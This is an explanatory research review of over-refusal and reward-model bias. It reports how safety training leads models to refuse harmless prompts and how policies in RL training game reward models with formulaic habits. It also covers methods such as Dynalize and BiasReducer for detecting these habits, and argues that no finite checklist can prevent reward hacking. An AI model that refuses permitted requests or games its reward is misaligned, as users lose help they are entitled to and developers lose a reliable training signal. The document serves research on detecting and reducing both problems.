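Studies disagree about whether models must refuse more harmless prompts to be safer. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful output. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench.

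| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that produced unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured safety. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that refuses often for any reason scores high on both safety and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful text, so a model could also pass by answering a harmful prompt safely. The studies also tested different models, and with only 21 of them, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Still, Qwen2.5 7B did well on both safety and over-refusal, and Airavata did badly on both.

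### Refusal can spread without a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can cause over-refusal on its own, so over-refusal in a chatbot isn't proof of a faulty reward model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used only this method to train three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked similar.

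Refusals began to spread early in training. The researchers tracked the total probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model assigned to a list of stock refusals. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, this total reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That figure comes from one prompt, and the list includes openings such as "No", which can also begin an ordinary answer, but the researchers saw the same rise across 300 general prompts.

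Their explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to similar prompts:

change in the probability of refusing prompt B ∝ K(A, B)

Here A is a harmful prompt in the training data, and K measures how similarly changes to the model's parameters affect its outputs for the two prompts. Lu and colleagues estimated K for small samples of prompts and found that it was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training.

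Adding lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data may not fully solve the problem. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied what happens when every lookalike has the correct label. They follow the margin

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

for a harmless prompt. Updates from different harmful prompts point in similar directions, so they add up. That combined direction is closer to the update that would teach the model to refuse the lookalike than to the one that would teach it to answer. Harmful examples can therefore raise m while the lookalike's own label is trying to lower it. The main measurements come from Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developer had already trained it to refuse, so the overlap may partly be a result of that training.

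Developers usually build reward models from language models, so the same kind of spread could affect them. Neither study tested this.

### What reward models prefer

To test whether reward models over-credit refusals, researchers have to score refusals on prompts where the right choice is known. The safety section of RewardBench does this with 740 pairs of answers. In 490 pairs, the better answer is a refusal and the other is harmful. The remaining 250 use harmless prompts from XSTest, and the better answer complies while the other refuses.

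The table shows how often six models chose the better answer in three of the five subsets, as Lambert and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Model | Dangerous requests (should refuse) | XSTest (should refuse) | XSTest (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
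| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25.0% | 51.3% | 92.4% |

Qwen1.5 scored the refusal higher on 58.4% of the harmless prompts. With 250 prompts, that is significantly worse than guessing. But Qwen1.5 and StableLM are chat models trained with direct preference optimization. The researchers scored answers with the implicit reward described earlier, which reflects how much training raised an answer's probability. The result shows that Qwen1.5's training favoured refusals, but developers wouldn't normally use this score to train another model.

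The purpose-built reward models at the top of the table did much better. ArmoRM made no mistakes on XSTest's harmful prompts but scored the refusal higher on 32 of the 250 harmless ones, so it was slightly biased towards refusing. This bias is specific to refusals and doesn't extend to caution in general, since many reward models penalise hedged answers.

An overall safety score can hide a strong preference for refusal. If every pair counted equally, a scorer that always chose the refusal would get 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs right, or 66%.

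Length may also affect these results. A refusal can take one sentence, while a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs. A reward model that over-credits length would choose harmful answers too often but do well on the harmless prompts, as UltraRM does. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *RM-Bench* by comparing answers in the three styles described earlier, for 157 harmless prompts and 284 harmful ones.

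RM-Bench's harmless prompts are a cleaner test than its harmful ones, because GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answers and the refusals. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but a much smaller model with its safety training removed wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could choose the refusal there because it was better written, without recognising the harm. Here too, always choosing the refusal would be right for 64% of the harmful and harmless prompts combined.

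The successor to RewardBench may be even less sensitive to over-refusal. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say that its 450 safety items test whether reward models correctly comply or refuse. But they also say that each item has only one correct answer, and that one of its four answers doesn't comply with the request while the other three do. If the correct answer is always the one that doesn't comply, a reward model that always preferred refusal would score 100%. The leading models' safety scores of 88% to 97% would then show that they rarely reward harmful compliance, but not that they avoid rewarding needless refusals.

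Benchmark labels can contain the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a RewardBench 2 item in which the user requests a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer labelled correct is a refusal on copyright grounds, while one labelled wrong is an outline for fan fiction. A reward model that preferred the outline would be marked wrong. Such cases seem to be rare, since the audit flagged only six safety items.

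### The data mix sets the direction

UltraRM scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues describe it as a model focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Best-of-N selection with UltraRM would often pick a harmful answer if the policy produced one, and reinforcement learning with it could weaken refusals the starting model already gave.

This follows from the labels. In the earlier example, labellers preferred the refusal in 90% of the pairs with alarming prompts. If they had preferred it in only 30%, the same crude reward model would score refusals 0.85 points below compliant answers, even when the prompt asked for help building a bomb. Real datasets also differ in whether they favour refusals, as the earlier comparison of LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's labellers showed.

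According to Lambert and colleagues, two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, differ only in how their developers filtered the same preference dataset. The alpha version scored 74.3% on safety and 91.6% on ordinary chat, while the beta version scored 61.0% and 95.3%. They attribute the safety gap to the removal of refusals, presumably from the beta version's data. The overall safety score doesn't show how the change affected harmless prompts.

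Changing the mix of training pairs can't fix a reward model that responds only to alarming words. If refusals won exactly half the pairs, the bonus for refusing would disappear, but the model would then score refusing and answering equally when a user asks how to build a bomb. Any other mix helps with either harmful prompts or harmless ones that sound alarming, and hurts with the other. To do well on both, the reward model has to learn what distinguishes them. Starling-RM-34B comes close, scoring 97.4% and 93.6% on the two halves of XSTest.

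### Judges that mistake caution for safety

There is less direct evidence about LLM judges. They seem to recognise refusals reliably. In the criminal-court study, three judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges gave similar rates of over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. Recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether it was warranted or whether an answer is safe.

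*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted a harmful answer because of its cautious wording. The prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics, which the judge cited when it called the answer acceptable. This is a single case, but the ethics section resembles the boilerplate safety advice that can satisfy a rubric. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that models built to detect harmful answers can also mistake refusal wording for safety.

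### Rewarding help as well as safety

In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, but it often refused controversial questions. *Constitutional AI*, a paper the company published later that year, attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Anthropic then used a language model to judge harmlessness against written principles and aimed to train models that explained their objections. The new models were less evasive, but with too much training they became preachy or added boilerplate to most replies to harmful prompts.

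OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses an LLM grader to check simple, specific statements about an answer, such as whether a refusal is judgmental, instead of making a broad judgement. The results adjust the reward from an ordinary reward model. The paper reports a combined score of 97.1 for avoiding both unsafe answers and over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback.

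In 2025 OpenAI described safe completions, a different approach that bases the reward on the content of the answer instead of on the decision to comply or refuse. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. If a bare refusal to the shopkeeper scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, it earns 0.1. A list of warning signs that scores 1 and 0.9 earns 0.9. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. The method still depends on the grader to distinguish safe details from dangerous ones.

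A reward that measures only safety gives refusals the maximum score. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) set the reward on harmful prompts to 1 minus the response's harmfulness score, so the policy can earn the maximum by refusing every harmful prompt. To keep it from refusing everything, they also train it on harmless prompts, where the reward measures helpfulness.

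Kim and Kumar's main addition is a separate reward for the reasoning the model writes before answering. On harmful prompts, the model earns a capped reward for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning and another reward for giving a safe final answer. They argue that considering these possibilities helps the model tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. When they gave the reasoning and the answer one combined reward, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Separate rewards avoided this.

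Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a version trained on a single reward for the final answer. The measure is the quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), which only lightly penalises a low score on one of the two. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, with perfect safety and no compliance. The higher combined score therefore doesn't show how much over-refusal fell.

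Lu and colleagues instead try to separate harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes before safety training begins. Their method, contrastive refinement, trains part of the model to represent the two groups differently internally, and standard fine-tuning on refusals follows. The table compares the two steps together with standard fine-tuning alone.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
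|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% to 83% | 72% to 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% to 71% | 95% to 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% to 85% | 93% to 91% |

The extra stage used XSTest's harmless prompts, so OR-Bench is the better test of whether the improvement carries over to new prompts. Adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data instead helped much less, and the models answered 69%, 53% and 59% of OR-Bench's prompts. The comparison isn't quite even, because contrastive refinement also used 500 additional harmful prompts.

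The method lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%, and an LLM judge preferred the answers of the model trained with it to the standard model's in only 46% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues also separate the two groups, but they do so during safety training, by removing the part of each lookalike's update that overlaps with the main refusal directions. They report up to 14% less over-refusal, in relative terms, than the next-best method, with safety preserved. Both methods change the policy directly, so we don't yet know whether they would also help a reward model distinguish harmless lookalikes from harmful requests.

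## How are over-credited features found that nobody listed?

Developers can watch which habits spread while a policy trains, or they can search the reward model for over-credited features beforehand. Watching the policy reveals habits that training produces, but only after they appear. Searching the reward model may turn up features that no policy would exploit. Several methods of both kinds use lists of known biases more than their descriptions suggest.

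### Reading the policy's answers during training

The counselling experiment in which replies beginning with "Okay" rose to about 60% was the baseline for a method called Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues designed Dynalize to find such habits and penalise them while training continues. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of those answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores and looks for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share. If it finds one that the current list doesn't cover, it adds a short description of the flaw to the list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the whole list:

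reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

For example, an answer that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, so it loses to an answer that scores 0.9 and triggers none. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

The researchers tested this on counselling and short stories, for 200 steps each. For the stories, they used a public reward model trained on people's preferences.

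| Benchmark | Training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval, counselling (1 to 6) | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0 to 100) | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize raised both the best and the final scores. It also slowed the decline, but both policies still finished slightly below their best.

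GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so the policies might only have learned to produce text that GLM 5.2 rates highly. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found gains at least as large. Baldo and colleagues don't describe a similar check for the stories.

The main benefit in counselling was less formulaic replies. About half of the gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural wording and avoiding repeated phrases and templates. Late in training, Dynalize scored 3.66 on that criterion, compared with 2.52 for the reward model alone. The difference was much smaller on clinical accuracy and competence, at 3.73 against 3.54.

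The study's only baseline for Dynalize was training on the reward model alone. Each penalty also adds a capable language model's assessment of what makes a good answer, which might help even without a search for new habits. A run with a fixed list of penalties, written before training, would show how much the search contributed.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

The search produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for creative writing. The penalised counselling habits included asking several questions at once, crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed, and explaining how an exercise affects the nervous system without being asked. In the stories, villains gave up their beliefs after one short speech, and epilogues kept restating the theme.

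Without penalties, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. One story about a galactic empire would look normal, so this habit is visible only across many answers. But Dynalize's penalties have to describe a flaw that a judge can identify in a single answer. The list therefore described "Okay, so" as filler that delays the useful part of a reply, although an occasional "Okay" does no harm.

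Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the policy reasons privately before it writes the story. The share of its reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize can't prevent a habit from starting. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as in the baseline run until the list gained an explicit penalty for such openings at step 47.

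Rare habits can go unnoticed for longer, because the search keeps a candidate only if it finds examples in at least two of the 16 groups. If a habit occurs at random in 1% of answers, a sample of 32 will include examples from at least two groups only about 4% of the time. The chance is 47% for a habit in 5% of answers and 84% for one in 10%. The language model also has to detect the habit and identify it as a flaw.

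Its instructions gave inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples of reward hacking, and several of the penalties it wrote match those examples. The search was therefore less open-ended than it first appears, although nothing in the instructions pointed to stories with instant conversions.

Baldo and colleagues also trained the policy on longer conversations, in which it replied up to four times to a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have penalised repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the search found some of the same patterns, including stacked questions.

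### Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a list of over-credited features could help developers repair a reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the counselling run, each with two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

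Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy was trained on it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. A new search produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward model even after developers correct specific biases.

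The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. Both contain a penalty called "Stacked multi-part questions", and both penalise lengthy restatements of what the patient said, unrequested clinical explanations, and questions that come with a list of possible answers. The policy may have switched to new habits, but the retraining may also have failed to remove some of the old ones. Researchers could check this by using counterfactual pairs to measure how much each of the original habits raises each reward model's score, but Baldo and colleagues don't report such a test.

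The correction may have created one of the new habits on the second list, ending a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night." Most of the original penalties were for saying too much, so the preferred answers in the new pairs were probably shorter, and the reward model could have learned to favour brevity.

The researchers' method of choosing preferred answers could also have preserved biases that the search missed. If the original reward model over-credited an unlisted feature, answers with that feature were more likely to score highly and enter the new data as preferred answers.

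This was a single retraining test on one task. Outside researchers can't repeat it exactly because the reward model is proprietary and the patient conversations are private. The test is good evidence that this repair failed, but weaker evidence about why it failed.

### Proposing explanations and testing them

Dynalize doesn't establish that the reward model scores responses higher because of the habit itself. Counterfactual pairs can test this, but someone first has to suggest which feature to change.

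RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, trains a language model to make those suggestions. The model receives a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and proposes features that might explain the difference. As in the tests described earlier, an explanation passes if adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer reduces its score. The researchers then train the model to prefer explanations that passed to ones that failed.

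One test used the confused question "Why are waves always on land?" The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model scored answers higher if they asked which type of wave the user meant. Adding such a question to a nonsensical answer raised its score from −4.16 to −1.69. Removing a similar invitation from a good answer lowered its score only from 4.63 to 4.31. The explanation passed the test, but the feature isn't obviously a bias, since a clarifying question could help this user.

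After training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of suggestions from GPT-4o without training. More than half of the explanations still failed, so developers can't rely on them without the counterfactual check.

To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the explanations, they had six suspected biases:

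- padding an answer with repetition
- more formal or polished wording
- restating details from the user's question
- adding neighbouring topics
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last is the most surprising, because reward models usually penalise hedging. They may lower the score for a vague hedge but raise it for an invented margin of error. In the paper's illustration, the rewritten answer claims "roughly 80–90% confidence", although nothing in the question supports that figure.

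Most of the others resemble known biases. The explainer was trained partly on examples that researchers had built in earlier studies to demonstrate reward hacking, including Bharadwaj and colleagues' altered answers. This may have made familiar biases easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

The researchers then added suspected biases to rejected answers and trained reward models to keep rejecting those answers. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

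| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data added | Targeted data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where it raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 1.1 points for ordinary data.

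A search can also use failed guesses to improve later ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds, which worked better than a one-round search. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with invented content or with redundant spaces, which few people would think to list.

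### Steering a policy towards the reward model's mistakes

An explainer that compares existing answers can't find a feature that none of them contains. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead generate new answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge.

To find bad answers with high scores, they first train a policy on reversed preference labels, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each point in the text, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and score the answer so far with each one added. They then choose a token based on how much it raises the score and how natural it is. If three likely tokens bring the score to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2, they favour the third. To find good answers with low scores, they use a policy trained on the correct labels and choose tokens that lower the score.

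They tested the method with 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward models on two safety datasets. It found underrated good answers more effectively than random changes or prompts based on a list of attributes. For overrated bad answers, which are the ones that matter for over-crediting, it did only about as well as those simpler methods.

The researchers then generated failures for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicted most confidently, since earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. They added the corrected examples and retrained. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, or when harmful words were capitalised, repeated or misspelled. They stayed about as accurate on unaltered answers. Although the search needed no list of features, the test covered only listed ones, so it can't show whether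 the reward models also improved against others.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method produces examples without identifying what they have in common. The examples are enough for retraining but less useful to a developer who wants to know which habit to watch for in the policy.

### Scoring every possible word

If an answer is only one token long, researchers can score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

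Two reward models from the same developer gave noticeably different rankings, with "love" first in one and "freedom" first in the other. The model that put "freedom" first gave "homosexuals" −11.31, one of its lowest scores. Few people would expect that word as an answer, so a low score alone proves little, but it scored even lower than code fragments such as "_headers" (−10.75), which aren't answers at all. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups score badly because they often appear in the rejected or unsafe examples in reward models' training data.

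Common words also tended to score higher. For a question about the greatest thing, this could be because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the association remained clear in five of the ten reward models. It was clear in two when they asked for the best thing ever and in eight when they asked for the worst. The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore mixed.

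Exhaustive scoring needs no list of suspected features, but it hardly extends beyond single tokens, because a vocabulary of 128,000 gives about 16 billion two-token answers. Single-token scoring can't find most of the habits in the Dynalize lists, such as stacked questions and sentimental epilogues, because they take more than one word. The researchers used an optimisation method to search longer sequences, which doesn't guarantee that every sequence is checked.

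### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers, then combines them into a score. Researchers can search those numbers, often with sparse autoencoders, for features that affect the score.

The LessWrong post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* describes an attempt to find over-credited features without choosing them first. The author acknowledges that the search didn't find every feature relevant to reward. A reader questioned whether the approach works better than looking for what the answers the model scores highly have in common. The author replied that the internal features could help with that too, by showing how one answer differs from another.

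BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues, gives up some of that openness to get features with clear meanings. The researchers begin with a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. They train an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to represent each listed attribute with one internal feature, using both natural answers and controlled rewrites. Then they find the direction C in which the reward model's internal numbers tend to move as that feature increases, and adjust the weights w that produce the score:

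new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

When λ is 1, moving an answer's internal numbers along C no longer changes its score. Suppose a reward model has only two internal numbers, accuracy with a weight of 2 and length with a weight of 1. If the two usually rise together by equal amounts, C is (1, 1), and the full edit changes the weights to 0.5 and −0.5. The reward model would then give much less credit for accuracy and penalise length. To limit such damage, Liu and colleagues choose λ so that the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of ordinary pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount.

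For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the listed attributes by how closely they correlate with the score and how much each edit would change the score. It then applies the highest-ranked edits, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard cases, by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and by 18.0 on the researchers' set of LMArena votes, which contains only votes for shorter answers with no extra Markdown. The last gain is the least informative, because penalising length and Markdown would also raise accuracy on that set. In tests with one edited reward model, policies became less verbose and less sycophantic, and an independent LLM judge rated their quality about the same.

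A developer can therefore use BiasReducer to find which listed attribute matters most for a particular set of answers. It can't identify a bias towards redundant spaces or the word "galactic" unless someone has already listed that attribute.

### Searching the preference data

Developers can also start with the labels, before they have a reward model to examine. Movva and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in their analysis of preference datasets, described earlier. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead turns people's choices into a short set of written principles, which developers can read and check for biases.

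*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains a reward model with 20 specialised parts and describes the examples that each part handles. One part handles requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. Such descriptions can show which kinds of prompt the reward model treats differently, but they are less useful for finding answer features that it over-credits.

Searching the labels can't reveal preferences that a reward model gets from the language model it was built on. The preference for vague answers described earlier may come from this source. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and concluded that they inherit biases about human values from the models they are built on.

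### What each search needs

None of these methods works without some prior knowledge, and the work involved differs a great deal.

| Method | What developers need at the start | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Dynalize | A training run and a language model that can recognise flaws | Judging about 100,000 answers over 200 steps |
| RewardExplainer | Scored pairs of answers and a reliable way to rewrite them | Two rewrites to test each explanation |
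| Steered generation | Preference labels and policies that write clearly good or bad answers | Scoring several possible tokens at each point in an answer |
| Scoring every token | A question with a one-word answer | Up to 256,000 scores per question |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, controlled rewrites and access to the reward model's internals | Training the encoder, after which edits are cheap |
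| Analysis of labels | A preference dataset | Describing the patterns and checking the descriptions |

The methods also differ in what decides whether a feature deserves credit. Dynalize uses GLM 5.2 for that decision, and RewardExplainer used GPT-5.5 to help filter the suspected biases. If those models share the reward model's preference for polished wording, for example, they may treat it as a merit and leave it off the list. People could review a sample of the features the models accepted as good, as well as those they flagged.

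These studies used different reward models and different measures of success, so they can't show which method misses the fewest features. Researchers could compare the methods by planting known biases in one reward model and counting how many each method finds, much as CHERRL did to test its detection agent. The result would depend on which biases they planted, because a method that easily finds a bonus for certain words might still miss a preference for stories in which the villain changes sides too quickly.

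## Why can no finite checklist be complete?

A checklist tests a reward model for named features. It is complete only if passing every item guarantees that training a policy to score higher on that reward model can't lower true quality. Several arguments show that a finite list of readable features can't generally guarantee this. Most of them prove only that a harmful error is possible, not how large it is or whether training would lead the policy to exploit it.

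### More answers than profiles

Suppose developers test for ten features, each of which an answer either has or lacks. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of features. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^510 different answers of 100 tokens, so many answers must share a combination. If true quality can take more than 1,024 values, at least one combination must include answers of unequal quality. A reward model could pass all ten tests and still score a worse answer above a better one with the same combination of features.

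Counting alone proves that there is a gap, but the gap may be small. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and the profiles sort answers into 1,024 equal bands of quality. Two answers with the same profile then differ by at most about 0.01, which hardly matters.

Real profiles don't always separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The two versions of the cyclist's solution have almost the same length, tone and format, but only one gives the right speed. Adding the item "Is the answer correct?" would separate them, but whoever applies the checklist would then have to solve the problem.

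### What optimization does with the remaining error

The effect of an untested error depends on how it relates to quality. For a single prompt, write the score as S = R + e, where R is true quality and e is the reward model's error. Let η = 1/β, so that a larger η means stronger optimization. The idealised solution given earlier then becomes:

probability of an answer at pressure η = starting probability × exp(ηS) / Z

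The mean of any feature f is the sum of f × starting probability × exp(ηS) over all answers, divided by Z. Differentiating with respect to η gives two terms, because Z also changes:

rate of change in the mean of f = mean(f × S) − mean(f) × mean(S) = Cov(f, S)

The covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the same rate for the start of training, where η is close to zero. Putting the score, the error and true quality in place of f gives three results:

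| Quantity | Rate of change as η grows |
|---|---|
| Mean score | Var(S) |
| Mean error | Var(e) + Cov(e, R) |
| Mean true quality | Var(R) + Cov(e, R) |

The mean score never falls, because a variance can't be negative. True quality falls when Cov(e, R) is below −Var(R), meaning that the reward model overrates worse answers by enough to outweigh their lower quality. This can happen only if the error varies more than quality does, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

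That condition may hold late in training even if it doesn't hold at the start. In this invented example, the policy's answers become similar in quality while the reward model's errors vary as much as before:

| Stage | Var(R) | Var(e) | Cov(e, R) | Rate for quality | Rate for error | Rate for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.05 | +0.85 |
| Late | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.11 |

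This reproduces the pattern Gao and colleagues measured. The derivation doesn't prove that every training run reaches the late stage. If the error stays independent of quality, for instance, optimization increases the error but never reduces quality.

Suppose a reward model passes a checklist, meaning its error has zero covariance with every listed feature. Each feature puts one constraint on the error, which is otherwise unconstrained. Even an error that depends only on listed features can pass.

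Suppose answers are either long or short and either confident or hedged, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose also that the reward model scores long, confident answers and short, hedged answers one point too high, and the other two combinations one point too low. The average error is then zero for long, short, confident and hedged answers alike, so separate checks for length and confidence miss these errors.

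Suppose also that the overrated combinations have a true quality of −0.5 and the others +0.5. The reward model then scores the overrated combinations at +0.5 and the others at −0.5, reversing their true order. With β at 0.5, the overrated combinations grow from 50% of answers to 88%, and average quality falls from 0 to −0.38.

Checking length and confidence together would reveal this error, as would an ordinary accuracy test on the same answers. But ten features have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and checking them all would still miss differences between answers that match on all ten features.

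The covariances also change as the policy changes, so a reward model that passes a test at the start of training may fail it later. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts optimization to another feature. They recommend testing the trained policy's answers for several features, but say that this certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel".

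### Many rewards fit the same preferences

More preference data won't necessarily remove the untested errors. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is long and has headings, while the other is short and has none. A reward model could give 1 point for length and none for headings, give none for length and 1 for headings, or give 3 for length and subtract 2 for headings. All three rules produce the same score difference on every pair, so they fit the labels equally well.

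The rules differ once a policy writes a long answer without headings, which earns 1, 0 or 3 points depending on the rule. A million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which rule is right. Lamparth and colleagues note that this problem doesn't depend on sample size, and that preference data can fail to distinguish a feature that is irrelevant to quality from one that is relevant.

A pair of long answers, only one with headings, would settle this case. But developers need such a pair for every set of features that always occur together, and they may not have thought of some of these sets. A bad reward model can therefore fit the data, although training might still produce a good one that also fits.

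### One feature, different effects

As with length and tables, the value of a feature can depend on the prompt. Repeating the date and destination helps someone who is booking a flight to spot a mistake, but repeating a trivia question only delays the answer.

Averaging over both kinds of prompt can hide the problem. Suppose bookings and trivia are equally common, and repetition adds 0.5 to quality for bookings and subtracts 0.5 for trivia. A reward model whose scores don't depend on repetition under-credits it by 0.5 for bookings and over-credits it by 0.5 for trivia. Its average error is zero, so it passes a test that pools the prompts, but it doesn't train the policy to repeat details for bookings and omit them for trivia.

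Developers could instead write a separate checklist item for each combination of feature and kind of prompt. Ten features and 20 kinds of prompt would need 200 items, and the kinds might need dividing further, since a traveller who has already confirmed the date doesn't need it repeated. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a feature as spurious only relative to a particular set of test answers. This definition rules out a checklist that applies the same standard to every prompt, though a reward model might still learn when repetition helps.

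### When is a proxy unhackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an imperfect reward can never mislead. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable, and raising one reward can never lower the other.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms earns more reward than a set the owner would prefer, so the reward is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen.

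That result depends on the robot never acting at random. Suppose it can, and compare two policies under the reward for attic and bedroom. One always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. The other always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 but is worth 1.5. The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

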